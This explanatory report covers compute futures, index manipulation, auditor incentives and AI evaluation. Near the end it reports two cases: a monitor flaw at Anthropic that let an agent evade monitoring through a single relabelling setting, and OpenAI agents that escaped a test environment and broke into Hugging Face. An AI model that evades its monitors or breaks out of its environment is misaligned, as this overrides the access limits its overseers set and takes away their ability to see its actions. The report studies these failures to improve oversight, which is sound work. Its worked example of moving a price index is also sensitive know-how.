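In May 2026 CME and Silicon Data announced a standard unit that converts other chips' hours into H100-hours. The contracts CME later specified are measured in plain GPU-hours, with separate futures for the H100 and B200. This avoids disputes over conversion rates, but it splits trading between two contracts and ties each to a chip that will go out of date. A company that rents other chips is protected against price changes only if the rents for those chips move with those of the H100 or B200. Carlton lists this correlation among the conditions for a successful future.

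### How a provider could move an index

Suppose a provider has a 20% weight in an index of posted prices. It buys 10,000 futures that settle on the index's average over a month, then raises its posted rate from $2.50 to $3.00 an hour for that whole month. If no other provider changes its price, the index rises by $0.10. Each contract pays the provider an extra 730 × $0.10 = $73, so 10,000 contracts pay an extra $730,000. At CME's fees for non-members, buying and settling the contracts would cost $68,500.

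CF Benchmarks' filters would not stop this, because the provider's price has risen by only 20%. They are meant to catch errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, and a provider that changes its price on purpose can stay within the limits.

The provider may lose customers, though. Suppose it rents out 1,000 GPUs at the posted rate, which brings in $1,825,000 a month. If half the customers leave and the others pay $3.00, its income falls by $730,000 to $1,095,000, so the scheme breaks even before fees and loses money after them.

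A provider that rents only 100 GPUs at the posted rate risks much less. Even if all those customers leave, it loses $182,500, and after fees it is still $479,000 ahead. It could have thousands of other GPUs on long private contracts, and those customers wouldn't notice the change. An index that weights providers by their listings would give it the same influence as a company with ten times as many GPUs for hire on demand.

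Pushing the index down can cost even less. The provider could sell 10,000 futures and cut its posted rate by $0.50. Its customers would have no reason to leave, and the cut would cost it only $36,500 on 100 GPUs. The trade would also look innocent, because a company with GPUs to rent has a good reason to protect itself against falling rents by selling futures.

Averaging the index over a month makes manipulating it much more expensive. If the contract settled on the index for a single hour, the provider with 100 GPUs could raise its price for that hour and risk at most $250 in lost rent. With a monthly average, it would have to hold the higher price for all 730 hours, which makes the scheme 730 times as expensive.

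Limiting how many contracts one trader may hold would also help. With a limit of 1,000 contracts, the gain falls to $73,000, which is less than the small provider could lose by raising its price but still twice the cost of cutting it. The limit would have to be 500 or lower to remove the profit from a cut, and that would also stop an honest company from protecting the rent on more than 500 GPUs.

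The example assumes that the provider can trade 10,000 contracts without moving the futures price against itself. In a new market with few traders it probably couldn't, and other traders might notice the odd posted rate and act on it. The danger increases as the futures market grows, unless the rental market on which the index is based grows with it.

Basing the index on completed deals instead of posted prices makes this trick harder but allows another. A provider could rent machines to a friendly company at $3.00 and return $0.50 through a separate contract. If such deals made up 20% of the index, they would raise it by the same $0.10. An index maker that checked the invoice would find a real rental at $3.00. It would have to examine the two companies' other dealings to find the refund, which is closer to an audit than to collecting prices.

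### The regulator's questions

Under existing American law, an exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and it must be able to monitor trading and prevent abuse. If a contract settles in cash, the settlement price should be reliable, public and timely, and it should come from a market that has enough trading and is itself hard to manipulate. These tests applied to compute without a special law, though someone had to decide whether compute could meet them.

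In its August 2026 request for comment, the CFTC gave a preliminary view that compute may not yet have some of the usual features of commodities with futures. It had three main doubts.

The first was secrecy. The CFTC asked whether to allow a contract whose price comes from private deals that the agency may be unable to observe or verify, and whether anyone had independently audited the data on those deals.

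The CFTC was also worried about dominant sellers, because the companies best placed to influence an index may be the ones that supply the capacity and report the prices. It asked whether each exchange should have to make an information-sharing agreement with every provider and trading venue whose prices enter the index. An exchange with such an agreement could compare a provider's posted rates with that provider's futures positions, and would have a good chance of catching the provider in the example.

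Its third doubt was about fungibility, or whether one unit can stand in for another. The CFTC thought the market would probably have to standardise the things that make prices vary, such as region and type of contract, before futures could meet its rules. It also left open what the commodity is, since a contract could be based on a volume of tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) instead of time on a chip.

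GPU-hours can't be stored, but the CFTC didn't think this ruled out futures on them. It pointed out that electricity has the same problem, and electricity futures have existed for decades.

The CFTC also asked whether futures trading would change how providers post prices, write private deals or allocate their capacity. A provider that now posts its rates mainly to attract small customers might stop posting them to avoid suspicion once millions of dollars depend on them, or start setting them to suit its own futures positions. Either change could make an index less accurate than it was before the futures launched.

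The regulator's chairman and the White House both supported a financial market for compute. The chairman, Michael Selig, who cast the only vote on the request, said that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute", as Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives* (2026) reports. In July 2025, the White House had recommended improving the financial market for compute.

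### The case for launching first

CME Group, whose New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) would list the contracts, sees the secrecy of the rental market as a reason to start trading. In its announcement, it says the futures will make current and future costs more transparent, and it compares compute with oil, which went from simple spot trading to a worldwide futures market. On this view, the CFTC is asking for a transparent market before it allows the futures that would make the market transparent.

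Futures for the next 36 months would give the public a view of what traders expect rents for computing power to be, and a small AI company could use those prices to judge a private offer. But prices based on on-demand rents would be a poor guide to what a large developer pays for a five-year lease. If the index is easy to move, futures prices would also mislead the people who relied on them most.

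*CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the CFTC received more than 100 responses. *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives* (Lai, 2026) summarises the response from Ornn, which wanted the CFTC to apply existing law through general principles, so that well-designed contracts could develop while the protections against manipulation stayed in place. Ornn would profit from an early launch, but its argument is reasonable. A detailed rule written in 2026 might require an index of H100 rents just as customers moved to newer chips, while a general duty to use a reliable price would still apply.

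However, under general principles, the exchange decides what counts as reliable. In the example, a monthly average, a position limit and an information-sharing agreement each made cheating harder, but each would also lose the exchange some business or require some effort. Pirrong's history of commodity exchanges suggests that exchanges adopt such measures slowly when the burden falls on their own members.

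### A launch that keeps moving

CME announced on 11 August 2026 that it planned to launch on 5 October. The CFTC issued its request for comment on 19 August and gave the public until 20 October to answer, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives*. The consultation was therefore due to end 15 days after the planned launch.

CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, objected almost at once. He questioned the long review when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). Launch order matters a great deal to an exchange because the first contract to attract many traders may keep them, even if a rival later offers a better index.

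An exchange that wants to list a new contract can either certify to the CFTC that the contract obeys the law or ask for approval and wait. Certifying is usually faster, but the CFTC can still hold up a contract it objects to. In July 2026 CME filed both ways at once for round-the-clock trading in crude oil futures. Markets Media's *CFTC Blocks CME’s 24/7 Trading for Crude Oil Futures* reports that the CFTC suspended the self-certified version until it had finished its review.

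On 21 September the CFTC told CME that it needed more time to review the compute contracts, and it extended the review by 45 days, to 9 November, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *CFTC延长审查期限，算力期货上市受阻* (2026). In November it decided on a further delay of at least 60 days, which would last until 8 January 2027 if counted from 9 November. *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 that draws on the Financial Times, says the CFTC planned more meetings with the companies that compile the indexes. A person familiar with the decision said the agency wanted the launch to succeed and would not let Wall Street hurry it.

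Waiting could hurt companies that wanted to buy protection on an American exchange. If rents jump again before the launch, as they did between October 2025 and March 2026, these companies will have to bear the increase themselves. But if somebody manipulated the first contracts, honest companies might avoid the next ones for years.

The delay didn't stop trading everywhere. On 3 December 2026 Compute Desk announced that futures on four of its indexes, covering the H100 and three newer Nvidia chips, were available on an exchange supervised by the Cypriot securities regulator. Only professional traders admitted as members may use the exchange. Professionals can better afford a loss than the public can, so this is a fairly low-risk way to find out whether anybody wants the contracts and whether the indexes are reliable. Many new futures attract almost no trade, so a listing is not much evidence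 of demand.

### Standard units in China

In China, government bodies have played a larger part in defining the unit of computing power. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, from KunlunMeta Research in Shanghai, describes a national standard and an industry standard, both from 2026, for adding up computing capacity across the country and connecting computing centres. These standards are more useful to planners than to traders because they count the speed a chip could reach in theory. That speed helps measure national capacity but is a weaker guide to how quickly a customer's job will finish.

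The Chinese company DataCanvas bills for computing power in a unit called "one degree of compute", both in its own AI computing centres and in those it manages for others. One degree equals an hour of computing at 312 trillion operations a second, so a chip rated at twice that speed supplies two degrees an hour. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology chose the unit as one of its model cases for 2025.

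Official support has not produced a common unit for computing power. Tianyi Cloud, part of the state-owned China Telecom, has its own "standard compute unit", with conversion rates that depend on the task. The KunlunMeta researchers found the term used publicly with at least five meanings worldwide, and proposed another unit.

The researchers also give a good reason why agreement is difficult. They calculated the value of several chips twice, once from the makers' data sheets and once from their own calibration. The two values differed by 74% for AMD's MI300X and by 31% for Huawei's Ascend 910B, in opposite directions. A unit based on data sheets would therefore favour some chipmakers and hurt others. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the researchers are promoting their own unit and say that outsiders can't reproduce the calibrated values from data sheets alone.

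In a small trial of their unit in August 2026, about 33,000 unit-hours were billed on ten servers with chips from four makers, in Shanghai's Zhangjiang district. The trial shows that a company can bill for mixed chips in one unit. Like DataCanvas's billing, it doesn't show that competing providers would accept the unit, or that a buyer would treat one provider's unit as equal to another's. By contrast, buyers in other cities accepted Chicago's grain grades.

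CME left conversion between chips out of its contract, whereas the Chinese units are meant to convert accurately. If a conversion unit worked, it could stay in use after any one chip became obsolete and bring all the trade together, but somebody would have to revise the rates whenever a new chip arrived.

### Which rules need the state

Traders have been good at making rules that both sides of a deal want. Rental periods, ratings, price indexes and contract sizes all appeared within a few years without any government ordering them. Competition between indexes also seems healthy at this stage, because nobody knows yet whether posted prices or completed deals make the better benchmark, and a regulator choosing one in 2024 would have had to guess.

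Private enforcement of long leases is also plausible, because missed payments are easy to see, the parties often need each other again, and courts can settle disputes. These are most of the conditions that supported trade credit in Vietnam and Eastern Europe. They don't hold when a provider slightly adjusts its posted rate to move an index, because the victims are strangers on the other side of a futures contract and may never learn what happened.

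The rule against manipulation already exists, but the means of enforcing it for compute don't. An exchange can see who holds its futures, but not whether a provider had machines for hire at the posted rate or whether a private deal included a secret refund. It also has little power over a provider that doesn't trade on it. The Chicago Board of Trade could discipline the grain elevator operators only after they came to need its futures.

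An index maker could try to get the information by contract, accepting only providers that let it inspect their records and disclose any futures they hold. But under CF Benchmarks' draft, the prices come from data feeds that providers and platforms already publish. Providers that gain nothing from being in the index might refuse to sign, and the draft requires at least five to calculate a price. Alternatively, the CFTC could make sharing the information a condition of listing and use its own legal powers against companies that won't cooperate. As of early December 2026, it had asked whether it should impose that condition but had not announced an answer.

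## Do auditors stay honest when the audited firm pays? Evidence from older audit markets

A company that rents out GPUs while hiding refunds has good reason to avoid an inspector who looks closely at its books. Most audit markets share this problem, because the audited firm usually chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no market with a different arrangement.

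Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a client that has just failed its audit. If the auditor hides the failure, it expects to keep the client for five more years and earn $10 million. If it reports the failure, the client leaves. If a false report were exposed, the auditor would lose $50 million, which is all its future income from this client and four others like it. With a 10% chance of exposure, a false report costs $5 million on average, so the auditor can expect to gain $5 million by lying.

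Several changes would make honesty pay:

| Change to the example | Gain from a false report | Expected cost | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $5 million | Lying |
| The chance of exposure rises to 25% | $10 million | $12.5 million | Honesty |
| The auditor has 12 such clients to lose | $10 million | $12 million | Honesty |
| An outside body assigns auditors at random | $0 | $5 million | Honesty |

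With five clients, the chance of exposure has to be above 20%. Random assignment stops the client from rewarding or dismissing the auditor. The client could still offer a bribe, but the bribe would have to exceed $5 million. If nobody ever checked the auditor's work, a small bribe would be enough, so random assignment also needs some chance of exposure.

Competition between auditors could discourage honesty by making it easier for a client to replace a strict auditor. It could also encourage honesty, since everyone else has more alternatives to an auditor who has been disgraced.

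### Audits before the law required them

Companies bought audits long before any law made them do so. Watts and Zimmerman (*Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, 1983) used the early history of auditing to support an explanation based on agency theory, which deals with people who manage other people's money. According to Evans (*Auditing and Audit Firms in Germany before 1931*, 2003), proponents of the theory claim that it explains how independent audits developed in Britain and the United States.

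Suppose the founders of a company want to sell shares worth $20 million, but investors expect the managers to take $1 million for themselves and so will pay only $19 million. If a $100,000 audit would prevent $600,000 of the theft, investors will pay $19.6 million, and the founders gain $500,000 after paying the auditor. The founders want an auditor whom investors trust, because a lenient one wouldn't raise the price.

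The economist George Benston found that independent accountants audited 82% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926, eight years before federal law required audits. The share had risen to 94% by 1934, but the exchange had started to require audits by then, so the 1926 figure is better evidence of voluntary demand. Neither figure measures the quality of the audits.

Insurers provided another private solution. In 1894 William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, set up a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical products for fire risk, and fire insurers paid for it. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose "UL" mark is still on many American appliances. An insurer has a strong reason to want strict tests because it pays when a faulty product burns down a building. It also handles claims from many fires, so it can learn fairly quickly which products cause them.

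Manufacturers later began paying for the tests, and the Underwriters Laboratories mark kept its value. An auditor can therefore earn a reputation while someone else pays and keep it after the audited firms start paying. But Underwriters Laboratories had little competition for much of its history, so a manufacturer that disliked its verdict couldn't easily go elsewhere.

It is harder to charge the users of an audit when they can share the result. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, used to charge investors for their ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites an observation that the agencies switched to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, when photocopying became cheap. Investors could then copy a rating from someone who had paid. An AI audit report would be even easier to copy.

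### Car inspectors with rivals nearby

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions, and drivers choose which garage to use. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Losing a customer matters more to the garage than losing the test fee, because regular customers also pay for repairs. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, needed more than $2,200 of service and repairs a year, and garages typically kept about half of such bills as gross profit.

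Each additional rival within 0.2 miles increased a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each additional rival, about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The effect remained after Bennett and colleagues allowed for the neighbourhood and each car's age, model and mileage.

Higher pass rates alone don't prove cheating, since garages in busy areas might be better at repairs. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at where a garage would gain the most from cheating. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city government, had no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other stations were nearby. Rivals also didn't affect the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

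The best evidence comes from a change in the test. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that take time to become ready again. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two indicators unready, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made it harder to hide faults this way. Nearby garages competing for customers raised the pass rate of the older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones. Making the test harder to fake seems to have removed most of the effect of competition, even though drivers could still choose their garage.

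New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did. The new garages had few regular customers and couldn't attract more with a low price. A young market for AI audits would also have many new firms with few regular customers, although these firms could compete on price.

The state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the garages in 2010, and with the help of customers' complaints it revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109. These checks and penalties did not stop the leniency that Bennett and colleagues found.

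### Bond ratings after a third agency grew

Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. A third agency, Fitch, issued fewer than one in ten ratings in a typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to see how the two older agencies reacted.

The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher for about one company in five, or one in nine after controlling more closely for each company's finances. Ratings also predicted default less well. Companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely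 when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn doubt that borrowers were simply shopping for the best rating, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated nearly all public corporate bonds whether or not the borrower paid. They think competition reduced the future profits that an agency could protect by being accurate. In the auditor example, if competition cut the income at stake from $50 million to $30 million while one client was still worth $10 million, the chance of exposure would have to exceed a third, instead of a fifth, to keep the auditor honest.

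The evidence that competition worsens assessments is weaker for bond ratings than for car inspections, because studies of bond ratings disagree. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. But a later international study, described in HKUST's *Market power and credit ratings globally and Japan* (2023), found that global agencies inflated their ratings more after losing market power.

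Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, provide more direct evidence about who pays. They compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Becker and Milbourn also cite research showing that competition improved the work of stock analysts. Institutional investors pay for that work indirectly, and the analysts make short-term predictions, so their mistakes soon become visible. A bond may not come due until 10 or 20 years after an agency first rates it, so mistakes in the rating can take much longer to appear. AI audits are closer to bond ratings in this respect.

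### Carbon credits and buyers who don't mind

A carbon credit is supposed to represent a tonne of carbon dioxide that a project, such as one protecting a forest, has kept out of the air. The project's developer hires an auditor to check its figures, and a registry then issues the credits.

Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles examined 95 carbon offset projects that earlier researchers had accused of greatly overstating their benefits. All were registered with Verra, the largest voluntary registry. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025), Coglianese and Giles linked 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 to these projects. The problem therefore extended beyond a few bad firms.

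Coglianese and Giles started with projects already under suspicion, so the figure doesn't show how often auditors are wrong. If 5% of all projects were bad and every auditor checked 20, about 64% of auditors would have approved at least one bad project by chance.

In *Beyond the Headlines*, Verra disputes one of the studies behind the accusations and says that some of the cases involved complex legal and governance issues rather than simple failures by auditors. A trade body for carbon auditors also objected, according to Carbon Pulse's *Auditor group rebuts study alleging systemic bias in carbon offset verifications* (2025). *Caveat emptor*, a reply to Verra published by reddmonitor, says that auditors had signed off in every one of a long series of scandals.

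In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles gives a more basic reason to doubt that reputation could fix this market: the developer, the auditor, the registry and the buyer all benefit when there are more credits. A company that buys credits to advertise itself as green may care more about their price than about the forest. Unlike investors, who lose money when they buy shares on the strength of false accounts, many buyers of carbon credits have no such reason to avoid a careless auditor. Some buyers of AI systems may likewise want an audit certificate mainly to show that they did their duty if something goes wrong.

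Carbon audits also depend heavily on the auditor's judgement. Giles counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit. An auditor who slightly favours the client each time could approve far too many credits without telling an obvious lie.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their licence every two years and could lose it for false reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

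The system hardly worked. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements. The three-year limit did little to help, presumably because an auditor known to be lenient could easily find another plant.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

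1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.

2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.

3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not when.

4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

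The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates, a type of air pollution, the auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit. The repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that would satisfy the regulator without looking too good.

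Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, and capping their readings reduces it to 0.14.

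The share of plants within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. This fits how the regulator punished plants. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the result might fade over time, for example if the people who repeated the readings began colluding with the auditors.

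### Which parts of the design mattered

The experiment tested all the parts together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus may have had an effect, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, just as the bonus began, while reports under the old system showed no such jump. But the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, so something else may have changed at the same time.

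Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. With a higher fee but no checks, an auditor could keep the extra money and do no more work. With checks alone, the auditor would still need to please the next client. If the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, even an auditor chosen at random would have reason to skip the measurements.

Gujarat later changed its scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) explains that India's national rules of 2025 also assign environmental auditors at random. But Mongabay-India reports that the rules don't mention conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid. If Duflo and colleagues are right,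 random assignment will achieve less when a plant can still bargain over the fee.

The United States added checks on financial auditors but still lets companies choose and pay them. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Three former heads of the securities regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt that requirement.

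In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019) measured the effect of the new inspections. The inspections reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, so the researchers could compare companies already under the new system with those that weren't yet. They looked at how share prices reacted to earnings news, because a surprisingly high profit should raise a company's share price more when investors trust its figures. Investors did respond more strongly once public oversight began, and trading after annual reports also increased.

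This is good evidence that inspections made audits more credible, though it measures investors' trust rather than the accuracy of the accounts. It also suggests that a government can improve an audit market without choosing the auditors itself. Gujarat's old rules also set penalties for dishonest auditors, but hardly anyone checked their work. Independent checks therefore seem to be the most important part of the design, and random assignment and pooled payment make them more effective by reducing what an auditor can gain from lying.

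Inspectors can also become lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) credits pressure from inspections with a substantial improvement in audits since 2002. But it asks whether the securities regulator or the PCAOB's new board is now trying to soften the findings, at least for the largest and most politically influential firms. A drop in reported faults could mean that auditors improved or that inspectors stopped looking as hard, and someone would have to repeat a sample of the inspections to find out which.

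### From smokestacks to AI models

In Gujarat, a second team could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney about ten days later. Some AI evaluations can be checked the same way. If an auditor reports that a model refused 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, another team can put the same requests to the same version of the model. The developer would have to keep that version available, and the team would have to allow for some random variation in the answers.

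Other questions are more like a carbon audit. Two competent teams might honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate or whether a model would deceive its users under pressure. A difference between their reports wouldn't prove that either was lying, so it would be a poor basis for an accuracy bonus. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could encourage auditors to report what they expect others to say and leave out unusual findings.

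AI auditors also have far fewer potential clients. Gujarat's experiment had 473 plants and, in its first year, 42 audit firms, while only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models. If the auditor in the opening example had just two clients, it would have $20 million of future income to lose instead of $50 million, and the chance of exposure would have to exceed 50% to keep it honest. A large accounting firm has many other clients, but a scandal in its small AI business might not drive them away.

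Random assignment would be weaker too, because a developer could try to stay on good terms with every auditor if only three were qualified. Each new auditor would need time to learn how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments save work but give the auditor and client more time to grow close.

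Proposals to pay AI auditors from a common pool, or to create a body that audits the auditors, could still reduce the reward for leniency. But Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because an honest report could lead the regulator to turn off their electricity. An AI developer will have less reason to fix the problems an honest auditor finds if no regulator, insurer or customer acts on the report.

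## How rules are forming in AI evaluation and auditing

Since 2025, AI evaluators, developers, accountants and standards bodies have written rules for AI audits, but developers are free to ignore most of them. American states have begun to give such rules legal force, though the main duties don't start until 2028, and for now developers still set most of the terms of audits.

### Standards without an enforcer

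Evaluators have written rules for themselves. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, in which Conrad Stosz and colleagues list minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. One of its rules, Kalkar and colleagues report, is that people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate relative directly own shares in it. In a public letter in September 2026, evaluators also asked for control over their own findings, broad access to AI labs and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

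Developers have published guidance too. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes how its member companies use outside assessments to confirm their own results, make their methods more robust and add expertise. It recommends these assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when that is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing evaluations, and the company hopes this advice will inform emerging standards. OpenAI has useful experience, but it also has an interest in what those standards require of its own evaluators.

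Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to address a different problem, that readers can't tell how much an audit proves. At level 1, the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

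The levels could let people compare audits without studying each one, as grades did for Chicago's wheat. The Chicago Board of Trade hired inspectors to apply its grades, but nobody yet checks whether an audit sold as level 2 meets that level's standard. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to do this. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Brundage's co-authors include staff of the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Strict accreditation may benefit established evaluators by keeping out cheaper rivals, though it could still improve the audits.

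The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission have a more developed system. Their 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. A customer can therefore ask whether a certifier meets a standard. However, the certificate covers how a company manages AI, and a company with good procedures can still release a dangerous model. Kalkar and colleagues find that there are not yet criteria or institutions for certifying the people who evaluate AI models.

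Insurance has also produced a standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint product from the professional body for American accountants and AIUC, a company that underwrites AI risks. The product combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's data controls, with certification under the AIUC-1 standard. The certification includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

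An insurer that pays for accidents has good reason to want strict tests, as Chicago's fire insurers did when they funded Underwriters Laboratories. But if its policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses no more from a $5 billion disaster than from a $50 million one, so it has no added financial reason to prevent the larger one. Insurance standards are therefore more likely to reduce the ordinary failures of business software than the catastrophes that worry legislators.

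### Evaluators inside the labs

Most outside evaluators have tested models remotely, which tells them little about how a developer uses its models internally. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get access similar to an employee's and usually work in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments.

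In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The system watched only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting could give an agent's activity a different label, which let it escape monitoring entirely. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so it is good evidence that evaluators find more flaws when they have deeper access.

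The second assessment followed an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

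Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. Anthropic chose Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator before deciding what Faculty could see and how it would report.

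On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. The table combines details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Four months. OpenAI picks the staff it can speak to and may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
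| METR | Alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks. OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to help debug them | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and welcomes the agreements, but concludes that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, makes the same criticism and adds that OpenAI can often approve individual members of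 a research team.

Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous, and compare them with resident inspection in other industries. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, and American meat plants can't slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. But these inspectors work for the government and the company can't send them away, whereas an embedded AI evaluator is there only with the company's permission.

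Kalkar and colleagues see the shift towards embedded evaluators as an early sign of capture, because developers set the terms of the visit. Charnock and colleagues would reduce that danger by having staff outside the lab review the findings and publishing detailed reports at least quarterly. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because evaluators may need to be inside a lab to find certain faults but may find it harder to report them if the lab decides whether to invite them back.

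### Access, time, money and publication

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much control a developer can have even when it cooperates. OpenAI first allowed METR and Redwood two days and later added two more visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI also removed non-public information from their report.

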